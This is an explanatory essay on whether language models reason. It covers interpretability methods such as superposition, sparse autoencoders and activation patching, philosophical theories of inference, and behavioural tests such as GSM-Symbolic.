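# Whether language models can reason, and what their neurons and features can tell us about it

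## What are the two questions, and what are neurons, features and chains of thought?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People argue about whether such a model reasons when it solves a problem or only reproduces patterns from its training text. Researchers in a field called interpretability study the numbers a network computes while producing an answer and try to work out what those numbers represent. Readers can easily mistake a result about what the numbers represent for a result about whether the model reasons.

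An example shows how the two questions differ. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly continued with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and the model may have done something similar. But its training text may also have contained a nearly identical sentence, in which case the model could have stored the ending. The question about reasoning is whether the model inferred the answer or recalled it.

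The question about representation concerns a smaller part of the model, such as a single neuron. A neuron is one unit of the network, and its activation is a single number. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the same problem to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, and identified individual neurons that contributed to the answer. They grouped neuron 10,965 of layer 6 under "Texas", while neuron 8,371 of layer 30 had the automatically generated description "words ending in 'un'". We can ask whether neuron 10,965 really stands for Texas, rather than cattle or the American South, and answer that without settling whether the model inferred anything.

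Answering one question doesn't answer the other. A neuron that tracks Texas might be active only because "Dallas" and "Texas" often appear together in text, while the model produces "Austin" by memorized association. A model could also use Texas as an intermediate step to reach "Austin" but represent the state across hundreds of neurons, none of which could be labeled "Texas" on its own.

### From tokens to a prediction

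Most language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token of the input with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that it learned in training. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what follows as a series of additions to that vector. Each layer has an attention part and a part called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Both read the current vector, compute something from it and add the result back in. If r(i) is the vector after layer i, a(i) the output of attention and m(i) the output of the MLP, then

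r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i), with r(0) the embedding.

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Layers can affect later layers only through this sum, as when layer 21 uses what layer 6 computed about Dallas. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

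Attention moves information between positions in the text. Each layer has several parallel attention heads. For a given token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to every earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1, then takes the weighted sum of what it reads at those positions. It computes the weights by comparing a "query" vector from the receiving position with a "key" vector from each sending position. A separate set of learned matrices determines what information the head moves. In the Dallas prompt, the prediction comes from the vector at the last word, "is". The embedding of "is" holds nothing about Texas or capitals, so attention has to bring that information in from earlier positions.

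The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result back down to the length of the stream. The numbers in the middle are the activations of the hidden-layer neurons, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. One common nonlinear function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Because the function acts on each neuron by itself, a single neuron is at least a sensible thing to examine. A single entry of the residual stream is a less sensible choice, because rotating the coordinates of the whole stream and adjusting the matrices to match would give exactly the same outputs.

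After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each pass produces one token, so if "Austin" comes directly after the prompt, any inference behind it took place inside the network before the model wrote anything.

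### Training, chains of thought and reasoning models

In pretraining, an algorithm sets these matrices by repeatedly adjusting them to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a body of text, which often runs to trillions of words. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Developers then train the base model on examples of prompts with good responses, and after that on human rankings of its responses.

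Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason, because it learned by predicting them. The training objective shaped the model's matrices, but we can't tell from the objective alone what they compute. They might carry out a sophisticated computation or just retrieve memorised endings.

A model can also write a chain of thought, which is text between the question and the answer, such as "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin". Each token of this text becomes input to all later passes, so the work can spread over many passes instead of fitting into one. People first obtained chains of thought by prompting models with worked examples or a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the development from prompting to models trained to produce chains of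 thought. One early method, STaR, had a model write rationales and then trained it further on the successful ones. Other work generated many candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and used a separate verifier to choose among them.

Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a chain of thought before answering. Reinforcement learning means that the model produces outputs, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more probable. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set out the procedure in detail. For a first version, R1-Zero, the company started from a base model and a template that asked for the reasoning inside one pair of markers and the answer inside another. For each question the system sampled 16 outputs. A rule checked the final answer against the known one, or ran the code against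 tests, and a second reward of equal weight went to outputs in the right format. Each output then received an advantage:

A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose all 16 outputs have the right format and 4 have the right answer. If the format and the answer earn one point each, the 4 correct outputs get a reward of 2 and the other 12 get 1. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct outputs get an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct outputs, including the chain of thought, and lowers it for tokens in the other outputs.

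This reward doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning, so a page of nonsense that ended in the right number would earn as much as a sound derivation. R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 itself DeepSeek first trained on thousands of examples in a conversational style and added a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance. The wording of R1's chains of thought therefore partly reflects a preference for readable text, not just what helps the model reach the answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) lists o1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 among the reasoning models whose implementation details are unknown, so it is hard to tell from outside how far the same is true of other models.

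### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons in large language models rarely seem to stand for just one thing. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that react to both poetry and dice. It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 describe the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. GPT-4 found a short description that accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation for only 5,203 neurons, under 2% of the total. That is a very low figure, though some of the failures may be GPT-4's fault.

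So researchers look for directions instead. The activations of n neurons at one moment are a point in a space with n dimensions, and a feature is a direction in that space that researchers take to represent one property, such as being about Texas. If feature 1 has direction W₁ and is present with strength x₁, it contributes x₁W₁ to the activations. When several features are present, their contributions add up. Each neuron corresponds to the direction along one of the axes.

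A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. It has room for many more that are nearly at right angles, and a network can use them to store more features than it has neurons. This is superposition. The smallest interesting case has three features and two neurons, with the features as vectors of length 1 set 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
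|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The column for neuron 1 has no zero in it. Its activation changes whichever feature is present, and somebody who recorded only that neuron would find it reacting to three things with no evident connection. (The neurons in this example can go negative, which a neuron with a ReLU cannot.)

The features can still be recovered. We can read off feature 1 by multiplying each activation by the matching entry in feature 1's direction and adding the results. When feature 1 is present alone, this gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. When feature 2 is present alone, it gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, a false reading caused entirely by the overlap between the two directions. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. ReLU removes it by setting negative values to zero, and does the same for every other pair of features.

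Features are read incorrectly when they occur together. If 1 and 2 are both present at full strength, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and each feature reads as 0.5, half its true value. If all three are present at full strength, the vectors cancel to (0, 0) and none can be read. The scheme therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning usually absent. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, features overlap in about one in twenty of the moments when any are present, compared with more than half if each is present 50% of the time.

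Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and saw this trade-off appear. Given five features and two dimensions, a network with a ReLU at its output stored only the two most important features when all five were common, and stored more, in overlapping directions, when they were rare. A network without the ReLU never gained from superposition. For three equally important and equally sparse features, the triangle above is the best arrangement. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of this carries over to real models, where features differ in importance and often occur together.

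Superposition implies that some neurons are polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. For example, two neurons can store two features in perpendicular directions, so that the features don't overlap. If those directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons will still respond to both features. A polysemantic neuron is therefore only weak evidence that the network stores more features than it has neurons.

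### Sparse autoencoders

In the worked example the directions were given. In a real model nobody knows them beforehand, and the usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the standard form. From an activation vector h the encoder computes feature activations f, and the decoder builds a reconstruction ĥ:

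f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f is longer than h, and the columns of W_dec are the feature directions. Training minimises, on average over many inputs,

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₛ),

which is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

The triangle shows why the penalty is useful. Its three directions add up to zero, so the activations (−0.5, 0.87) equal feature 2 at strength 1, but also feature 2 at strength 2 plus features 1 and 3 at strength 1 each. Both descriptions reconstruct h perfectly, but the feature activations sum to 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so the penalty is smaller for the first. The penalty also shrinks feature activations below their true strength. For one feature whose true strength is 1, the best value of f minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which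 gives f = 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ is 0.2. Later designs are meant to avoid this shrinkage, for example by keeping only the K largest feature activations and dropping the penalty.

Someone then has to label each feature, usually by reading the passages on which it is most active. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes two checks on a label, sensitivity and specificity, using a Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was sensitive to the bridge because it became active on mentions of it in several languages and on pictures of it. It was also specific, since it reached its highest values only for the bridge. Sensitivity alone would not have ruled out a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general.

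A low loss doesn't guarantee that the model itself computes with these directions, because the objective rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction. A dictionary also isn't always necessary. Arora and colleagues studied the task of choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are" in Llama 3.1 8B. They kept about 200 ordinary neurons active and held all the others at their average values, which barely reduced the model's preference for the correct verb. The same number of sparse-autoencoder features did no better. A neuron that responds to many things across all text can apparently still be a good unit for studying one task.

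### Probes and interventions

A probe tests whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. The experimenter collects activations for many inputs with known labels, such as prompts about cities in Texas and prompts about cities elsewhere, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds on prompts it has not seen, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Philosophical accounts of representation generally require the model to use the information as well. To test for use, the experimenter performs an intervention, changing the activations and seeing what happens to the output.

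One kind is removal, or ablation, in which the experimenter replaces a component's activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. If the behaviour breaks down, the component was necessary for it on those prompts. Millière and Buckner cite a study in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations damaged its subject–verb agreement. Ablation can miss a component that contributes to the behaviour, because if two components do the same job, removing either one may change nothing. It can also make a component look necessary when it isn't, because the later layers may never have received the replacement value in training, and that alone can damage the output. Rai and colleagues give the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose average is the centre, where no real activation falls.

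Swapping, or patching, reduces this problem because the new value comes from an actual run of the model. Rai and colleagues use the prompts "The capital city of France is" and "The capital city of Italy is". Experimenters record the activations on both prompts, then run the Italian prompt again with one component set to its value from the French run. If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component is sufficient, to some degree, to restore the French answer. To test whether the component was needed for "Paris", they put its Italian value into the French run. They usually measure the gap between the logits of the two answers, so that they can detect partial effects as well as complete changes of answer.

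Amplification, or steering, multiplies an activation or holds it at a high value. When the Anthropic researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a feature with this effect is more than a passive correlate. But ordinary text never activates the feature that strongly, so the experiment is much better evidence that the feature can change the output than of what it contributes at its usual strength.

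## What would count as reasoning?

Philosophers have proposed several definitions of inference, which differ on how much has to happen for a move from one thought to another to count. An example from Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012) makes them easier to compare. Boghossian describes waking up and remembering that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so he concludes that the streets are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. Logicians call this pattern modus ponens: if P then Q; P; therefore Q.

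We can give a language model the same premises and let it finish the sentence "So the streets are". We can also give it a version with invented words: "If the florp tived, then the quells are dask. The florp tived. So the quells are". A model that continues the first prompt with "wet" may only have learned that rain and wet streets go together in text, and might write "wet" even without the conditional. It can't have learned such an association for the invented words. But "dask" doesn't prove that the model made an inference, because it could have copied the word that followed "the quells are" earlier in the prompt. One control is to change the second premise to "The florp did not tive". Nothing then follows about the quells, but a model that only copies will still write "dask".

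### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian uses "inference" to mean reasoning with beliefs, in which a person starts with some beliefs and ends up adding or dropping some. He leaves out automatic processes below awareness, such as detecting which of two objects is farther away. His best-known requirement, the Taking Condition, is that the thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. In the rain case, believing both premises and then finding oneself believing that the streets are wet is not enough for inference.

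Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, defends the condition on the ground that reasoning is something people do. We criticise a person for a hasty or biased inference, whereas misreading a facial expression is more like falling for an optical illusion. In Valaris's example, Tom believes that certain spots on a face are a demon's mark and that anyone who has them will soon die. He sees the spots on Bob and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are in fact a sign of advanced disease, so the premise does support the conclusion. Tom still reasons badly, because he has no good grounds for taking the premise to support the conclusion.

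A language model would need beliefs to meet this condition, so, as Millière and Buckner point out, models can't reason in this sense if they have none. They describe a proposal with four tests for a belief-like state: it should track the truth, be consistent with other such states, be readable by the same method across subjects, and guide the model's output. Current methods do poorly on these tests. For example, some probes trained to pick out true statements did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues propose a less demanding standard. They argue that, if we understand belief in a way that doesn't involve consciousness, our ordinary habit of ascribing beliefs gives us some reason to ascribe them to chatbots too, though further evidence could defeat that reason.

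Even a model that has beliefs about rain might not take them to support a conclusion. To show that it does, an experimenter would have to find a state in the model that represents the premises as supporting the conclusion, then show that the model stops drawing the conclusion when that state is removed. If the model writes "this follows by modus ponens" after its answer, that doesn't show that such a state exists or affects the conclusion. The invented words raise another problem for the account, because no person or model believes that the florp tived. We can suppose that it did and see what follows, but a definition of inference as reasoning with beliefs doesn't obviously cover supposing.

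Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that inference doesn't need the taking condition. Part of his case is a regress that Boghossian himself identified. Suppose that taking is a belief that the premises support the conclusion. That belief needs justification, and if the justification comes from another inference, that inference needs its own justified belief about support, and so on without end. Boghossian avoids this by treating taking as an intuition, which can justify a belief without needing justification itself. But the thinker still has to combine "P supports Q" with P to reach Q, and that step looks like another inference by modus ponens. Boghossian has replied with the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left, and who acts on that intention without inferring anything. Smithies thinks the player does infer, very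 quickly, from the intention and the belief that the ball is coming to his left.

His examples of toddlers and dogs are harder to answer. A toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" seems to have inferred that her father is home, and a dog that grabs its ball at the same sound seems to know who is there. Presumably neither has the concept of one thing supporting another. Boghossian could deny that they infer anything, but then he has to explain their knowledge in some other way or deny that they have it. His main argument is that we hold people responsible for their reasoning, and we don't hold toddlers or dogs responsible for theirs. Smithies answers that we don't hold toddlers responsible for their actions either, but they still act for reasons.

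Dropping the Taking Condition removes only one obstacle for language models. Smithies still requires that the premises and the conclusion belong to the thinker and not just to a subsystem, and he suggests that a state may belong to the thinker only if its content is accessible to consciousness. A system without consciousness could fail that requirement however well it handled florps. *“Reasoning” models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, concedes that the philosophical tradition risks over-intellectualizing inference, but recommends the richer notion to engineers who want to build agents that better judge their own evidence.

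### Logical rules without awareness

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, drop the requirements of consciousness and taking but keep the requirement of logic. They define a bare inferential transition as a step from one mental state to another that meets three conditions. Both states must be "discursive", meaning they have parts, as a sentence does. The system's architecture must contain a rule that the two states satisfy because of how their parts fit together. No other factor may be responsible for the step.

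The sentence "Bananas are often yellow" has a right way of dividing into parts, and a cut through the middle of a word gives nonsense. A picture of a banana can be cut anywhere, and each piece will still show part of the scene. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's example of a rule that works on sentence-like parts is the step from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow", which would work for any adjective and noun. Modus ponens is also such a rule, because it applies to any P and Q. A fixed routine that goes from "it is raining" straight to "the streets are wet" is not, even if it never fails, because it applies only to rain and streets.

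The system only has to produce a state that fits the "then" part of the rule whenever a state fits the "if" part, other things being equal. It doesn't have to represent the rule anywhere. If it had to, it would need another rule for applying the first, and so on forever, as Lewis Carroll showed in 1895. Engineers use "architecture" to mean the arrangement of layers and attention heads, but here it also covers rules the system follows in this way. In this looser sense, a rule that a transformer learned in training and stores in its matrices could presumably count as part of its architecture.

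Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment suggesting that people make such transitions without noticing. Subjects saw "If p then q" for two and a half seconds, then p for 50 milliseconds, hidden between other images that kept subjects from being aware of it. This made q easier to process. When the hidden item was q, p became no easier to process, although subjects had just read both p and q in the conditional. A mere association between p and q should have helped in both directions.

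Associations also respond to evidence differently from inferences. Someone who learns that bananas are really red will stop inferring that a banana is yellow. But a good argument won't break the association between bananas and yellow, which fades only if the two repeatedly occur apart. We could test a model in a similar way by adding to the rain prompt that the streets in this town have roofs and stay dry. If the model still gives "wet" a high probability, it is probably relying on an association.

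Test scores alone can't show whether a system makes bare inferential transitions. A system with modus ponens in its architecture can seldom get the answer right because something else interferes, while another system can get it right every time by association. Interference could become an excuse for any failure, so Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count an error as a performance error only if another system interrupted the normal process or something went wrong at a lower level, such as the neural one. Millière and Buckner mention evidence that a language model's stored knowledge of the world can override its general procedure for syllogisms, which would be an interruption of this kind.

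The format condition is probably harder for language models to meet. A discursive state has one correct division into parts, but the same activation vector can equal several sums of features, as with the three overlapping directions described earlier. A sparse autoencoder picks one of those sums, which may not be the one the model uses. An experimenter would need to show that "florp" and "tived" remain separate parts inside the model, and that the next step depends on how they are combined.

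### The same procedure for any content

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, distinguishes content-specific from non-content-specific computation, a distinction that doesn't depend on a sentence-like format. A computational step is content-specific if it leads from truths to truths, or to likely truths, only because of the particular contents at each end. Going directly from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" works because dogs bark, and learning this step doesn't teach a system what to conclude about parrots. Going from "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man" to "Socrates is mortal" is non-content-specific, because knowing how a system should treat these premises tells us how it should treat "All meerkats are skittish, Oleg is a meerkat".

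This requirement is weaker than Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's. Shea discusses game-playing systems that store every screen they have encountered and the rewards that followed. To judge a possible action on a new screen, such a system averages the rewards that the action earned on stored screens, giving more weight to screens similar to the new one. It performs the same calculation whatever the screens show, so the calculation is non-content-specific. But a stored screen is a list of numbers with nothing like the grammar of a sentence, and averaging isn't a rule of logic, so the system makes no bare inferential transition.

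Whether a model reasons has to be judged at the right level of description. A transformer multiplies vectors by matrices in the same way for every input, and if that were enough, every neural network would count as reasoning. Shea applies the distinction to the patterns of activation that represent things, such as the pattern for "dog" and the pattern for "barks". The fact that a model is "just matrix multiplication" is therefore not evidence for or against its ability to reason.

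A model could answer both of our prompts correctly without passing, because it might reach "wet" by association and "dask" by a general procedure. To show that it passes, an experimenter would have to find that the same internal steps lead to both answers, for instance by swapping activations between the two runs. Shea treats which kind of computation a network performs as an empirical question. In 2021 he thought that steps between the layers of image classifiers were often content-specific, but he noted evidence that some transformer components do more general work, such as attending to whichever word is the object of a sentence. Millière and Buckner report that researchers have since found transformers that learned content-independent procedures for formal tasks.

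Shea thinks people take content-specific steps too, and doesn't call these steps a defect. Somebody who thinks "whale" may go straight to "mammal" without using any premise about whales in general. These steps are quick, but a system that relied on them alone would need a prepared response to every sequence of inputs it might meet, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. A general procedure can handle a new sequence at once, but it needs more computation when it runs. Shea thinks people get the benefits of both because the same concepts can be used in either kind of step.

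### Inference without sentences or logic

The least demanding account is Buckner's lower bound for inference, which he proposed to include animals without language. As Millière and Buckner describe it, an animal can infer by judging that its situation resembles a familiar kind, using something like a mental map and rules of thumb that work well in its environment. The states don't need a sentence-like format, and the rules don't need to be logical. Newen and Sreckovic, in *Rethinking Inference*, similarly reject the assumptions that thought requires language and that inference requires explicitly following rules. *How to reason without words* goes further and argues that human inference from premises also works through judgements of similarity and category.

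For a language model, the lower bound would require procedures that generalise and respond to structure. These procedures could operate directly on the model's vectors, but they would have to do more than recall memorised pairs of input and output. Blockhead, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, fails to meet even this lower bound because it holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in a giant table of all possible exchanges. Language models do memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner note that the models also produce text that isn't in their training data, and can memorise only a limited amount.

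We could test the lower bound on the rain case by varying the circumstances, for example by supposing that somebody hosed down the street, or that it rained but the street runs through a tunnel. A model might handle many new cases like these by comparing them with situations in which things get wet, without applying modus ponens. It could fail on florps, because an invented situation resembles very little else, and still arguably meet the lower bound.

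It is hard to say where this account stops applying, because associations also spread to similar cases. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) accepts that there is no sharp boundary and proposes a continuum from merely causal transitions to conscious inferences in language. The table lists what each of the four accounts requires of a model that completes the rain and florp prompts.

| Account | Requirement | Evidence that would satisfy it |
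|---|---|---|
| Taking Condition | The thinker believes the premises, takes them to support the conclusion, and concludes because of that | Belief-like states, plus a state representing support that the model needs in order to conclude |
| Bare inferential transition | The architecture applies a logical rule to sentence-like states | Separate internal parts for "florp" and "tived", and a step that depends on how they combine |
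| Non-content-specific computation | The same procedure works whatever the content | The same internal steps leading to both "wet" and "dask" |
| Lower bound | Steps generalise and respond to structure, in any format | Good answers about new situations that the model has not memorised |

Suppose that an experimenter finds one procedure behind "wet" and "dask", shows that it handles the control with "did not tive" correctly, and finds no sentence-like parts in the activations. The model then performs a non-content-specific computation and very likely meets the lower bound. As far as anyone can tell, it makes no bare inferential transition, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model takes one thing to support another. Two people could agree on all these findings and still disagree about whether the model reasons.

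Millière and Buckner's verdict also depends on the account of reasoning. They call the case that language models reason "somewhat tenuous" on views that require personal attitudes and endorsement. On naturalistic accounts, they find increasingly suggestive evidence that the models can meet the requirement "in principle, if not in practice". They also suspect that part of the dispute is over what the word "reasoning" means.

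### Can a next-token predictor reason at all?

Some critics think this evidence is unnecessary because the way language models are built already rules out reasoning. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues this using Markov chains, processes whose next state depends only on the present one. A language model reads a limited number of tokens at a time. If we treat the text in that window as the state, the model is a function that assigns each state a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts this function to match the frequencies in a body of text. Nothing in this procedure enforces logic, so Højer concludes that any logical consistency in the output is a regularity the model learned from its data. He would replace the word "reasoning" with "inference", by which he means statistical prediction, not inference in Boghossian's sense.

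Højer also proposes a way to measure how closely a model follows a rule such as modus ponens. For every x and y where y follows from x by the rule, the model should satisfy

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ,

where a smaller δ means a more reliable model. If a model gives "wet" a probability of 0.98 and "dask" 0.90, then δ is 0.10 for these two prompts. The model should also give nearly the same probabilities when we change the prompt without changing its logic. Højer measures this with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and calls the largest distance allowed ε. If reversing the order of the premises moves 0.20 of the probability from "dask" to another word, the distance is 0.20. (To compare the rain prompt with the florp prompt in this way, we would first have to match "wet" with "dask", since the right answers are different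 words.)

Højer thinks even good scores would show only that κ is stable. But describing a model as a Markov chain doesn't exclude much. A theorem-proving program with limited memory is also a Markov chain, with probabilities of only 0 or 1, and it applies modus ponens perfectly. So the argument has to rest on how language models came to be, and there it runs into the redescription fallacy.

Millière and Buckner find two mistakes in that fallacy. It ignores the later stages of training, which optimise models for other things, and it treats a system's training objective as a complete description of what the system does. The first point only slightly weakens Højer's argument, because he discusses reinforcement learning, and rewarding correct final answers doesn't enforce valid steps any more than next-token prediction does. The second is a more serious objection, because a training procedure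 that doesn't require a general rule may still produce one if the rule helps the model predict text or earn rewards. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly object that arguments from the causal history of language models tend to assume their conclusions.

Højer is right that training doesn't guarantee that a model will reason validly, but people aren't guaranteed to either. They are more likely to accept an invalid syllogism when they find its conclusion believable, and we don't usually say they can't reason for that reason. The reply to Højer doesn't settle whether any particular model has learned modus ponens, which we can only find out by studying the trained model.

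Mathematicians can prove that transformers built in a given way cannot compute certain things. Millière and Buckner mention problems with inherently serial steps that no transformer can solve in a single pass, although some become solvable with a chain of thought. These proofs identify a class of problems and show why transformers can't solve them, but a single modus ponens is far too simple to fall in that class.

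Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, give a different argument, about abduction, which is inference from an effect to a possible cause, as when somebody sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. They distinguish weak abduction, which only produces a hypothesis, from strong abduction, which picks the best of several. In one of their examples, a user reports that Alice found Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor beside a spilt cup of coffee. The model gives two possible explanations, that Bob slipped on the coffee or that he fainted, and ranks slipping as more plausible. Floridi and colleagues agree that this looks like weak abduction and even an attempt at the strong kind. But they think language models only produce likely text, which has the form of an explanation because the training data contains so many explanations written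 by people.

The dialogue about Bob can't support that conclusion by itself, since Floridi and colleagues composed it as an illustration and nobody examined how a model arrived at the answer. Using probabilities doesn't disqualify a system either. Floridi and colleagues say that a Bayesian network, which calculates the most probable cause of a patient's symptoms, effectively performs inference to the best explanation. The random choice of a token also comes after the network has calculated its scores, and a user can remove that randomness by always taking the token with the highest score. Floridi and colleagues reply that the process would still be stochastic because training started from random weights, but that is again a fact about the model's history. They need to show that the model never represents slipping and fainting as rival explanations and compares them. The answer about Bob can't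 show this, because it would read the same whether or not the model made that comparison.

Floridi and colleagues make a better point when they conclude that language models generate hypotheses but, without added tools, don't test them against the world. Models sometimes invent syndromes or studies to support a diagnosis, and they tend to offer an explanation where a careful person would say there isn't enough information. The lack of testing is a good reason not to rely on the model's account of Bob's fall, but a weaker reason to deny that the model inferred anything. Somebody who reads about Bob in a newspaper can't test the explanation either, and can still infer that he slipped.

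## What can a model's behaviour show about whether it reasons?

Most of the evidence about reasoning in language models comes from setting them problems and marking the answers. Blockhead, the lookup machine mentioned above, shows why such evidence can't be conclusive in principle. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagined programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are always sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the judge replies, it repeats the search using all three sentences. It will respond sensibly for the whole hour, whatever the judge types, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever reply it gives.

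Block argues against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to anything one is told. His machine has that capacity but, in his view, isn't intelligent, so he concludes that intelligence also depends on how a system produces its responses. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. He claims only that echoing somebody else's answers isn't enough for intelligence. He doesn't specify what kind of processing is needed, and he accepts that Martians whose minds work very differently from ours could be intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine's fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

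No language model is a complete lookup table of this kind, because the table would be far too large. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Nearly all are gibberish, but even if only two tokens made sense at each step, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ sensible strings, or about 10³⁰, far more than the ten trillion (10¹³) tokens a model might be trained on.

Block estimated that his machine would need to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, but replied that it only has to be logically possible, which is enough to refute a definition of intelligence. But anyone testing a real model knows that its memory is limited, and can rule out a complete table of conversations in advance. Block considers a critic who adds such a limit to the definition, requiring a system to respond sensibly without an exponentially growing search. He answers that the critic has conceded his point,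 because the new definition depends on what happens inside the system. We can also concede that correct answers don't logically guarantee reasoning. Combined with what we know about a model's size, they can still be good evidence of how it works.

A model could still store many smaller pieces, such as the usual solution to a type of school problem, with blanks for the numbers. A test is therefore more informative the less its problems resemble anything the model could have stored.

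### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what a subject does on a test, from competence, the general ability the test is meant to measure. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) complain in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that most AI studies report only performance and assume that competence matches it. A subject can do well on a test without having the general ability, or have the ability and still do badly.

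Performance exceeds competence when the subject uses a shortcut. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, mentions Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof and stopped when the questioner unknowingly moved at the right number. When psychologists used questioners who didn't know the answer, Hans failed.

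Performance falls short of competence when something unrelated to the ability gets in the way. A student who can do long division may misread a digit or run out of paper. Similarly, a language model may reach a limit on how much it can write, have trouble reading an image, or give its answer in a format that the marking program rejects. Hans's examiners took away a cue and kept the arithmetic the same. Here, the examiner should instead remove the obstacle, for example by giving the student more paper, and see whether the answer improves.

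### Familiar problems with new details

Researchers often look for shortcuts by changing a problem's surface details while keeping its structure. In October 2024, *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, applied this method to school mathematics. It turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a widely used test, into templates with gaps for the names and numbers. Filling in each template 50 times produced 50 versions of the set, or 5,000 problems, that need the same steps as the originals. Anyone who knew the steps should do about equally well on every version, but many models didn't. Some scored more than ten percentage points higher on one version than on another, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The strongest models' scores varied much less, and GPT-4o's average hardly differed from its score on the originals.

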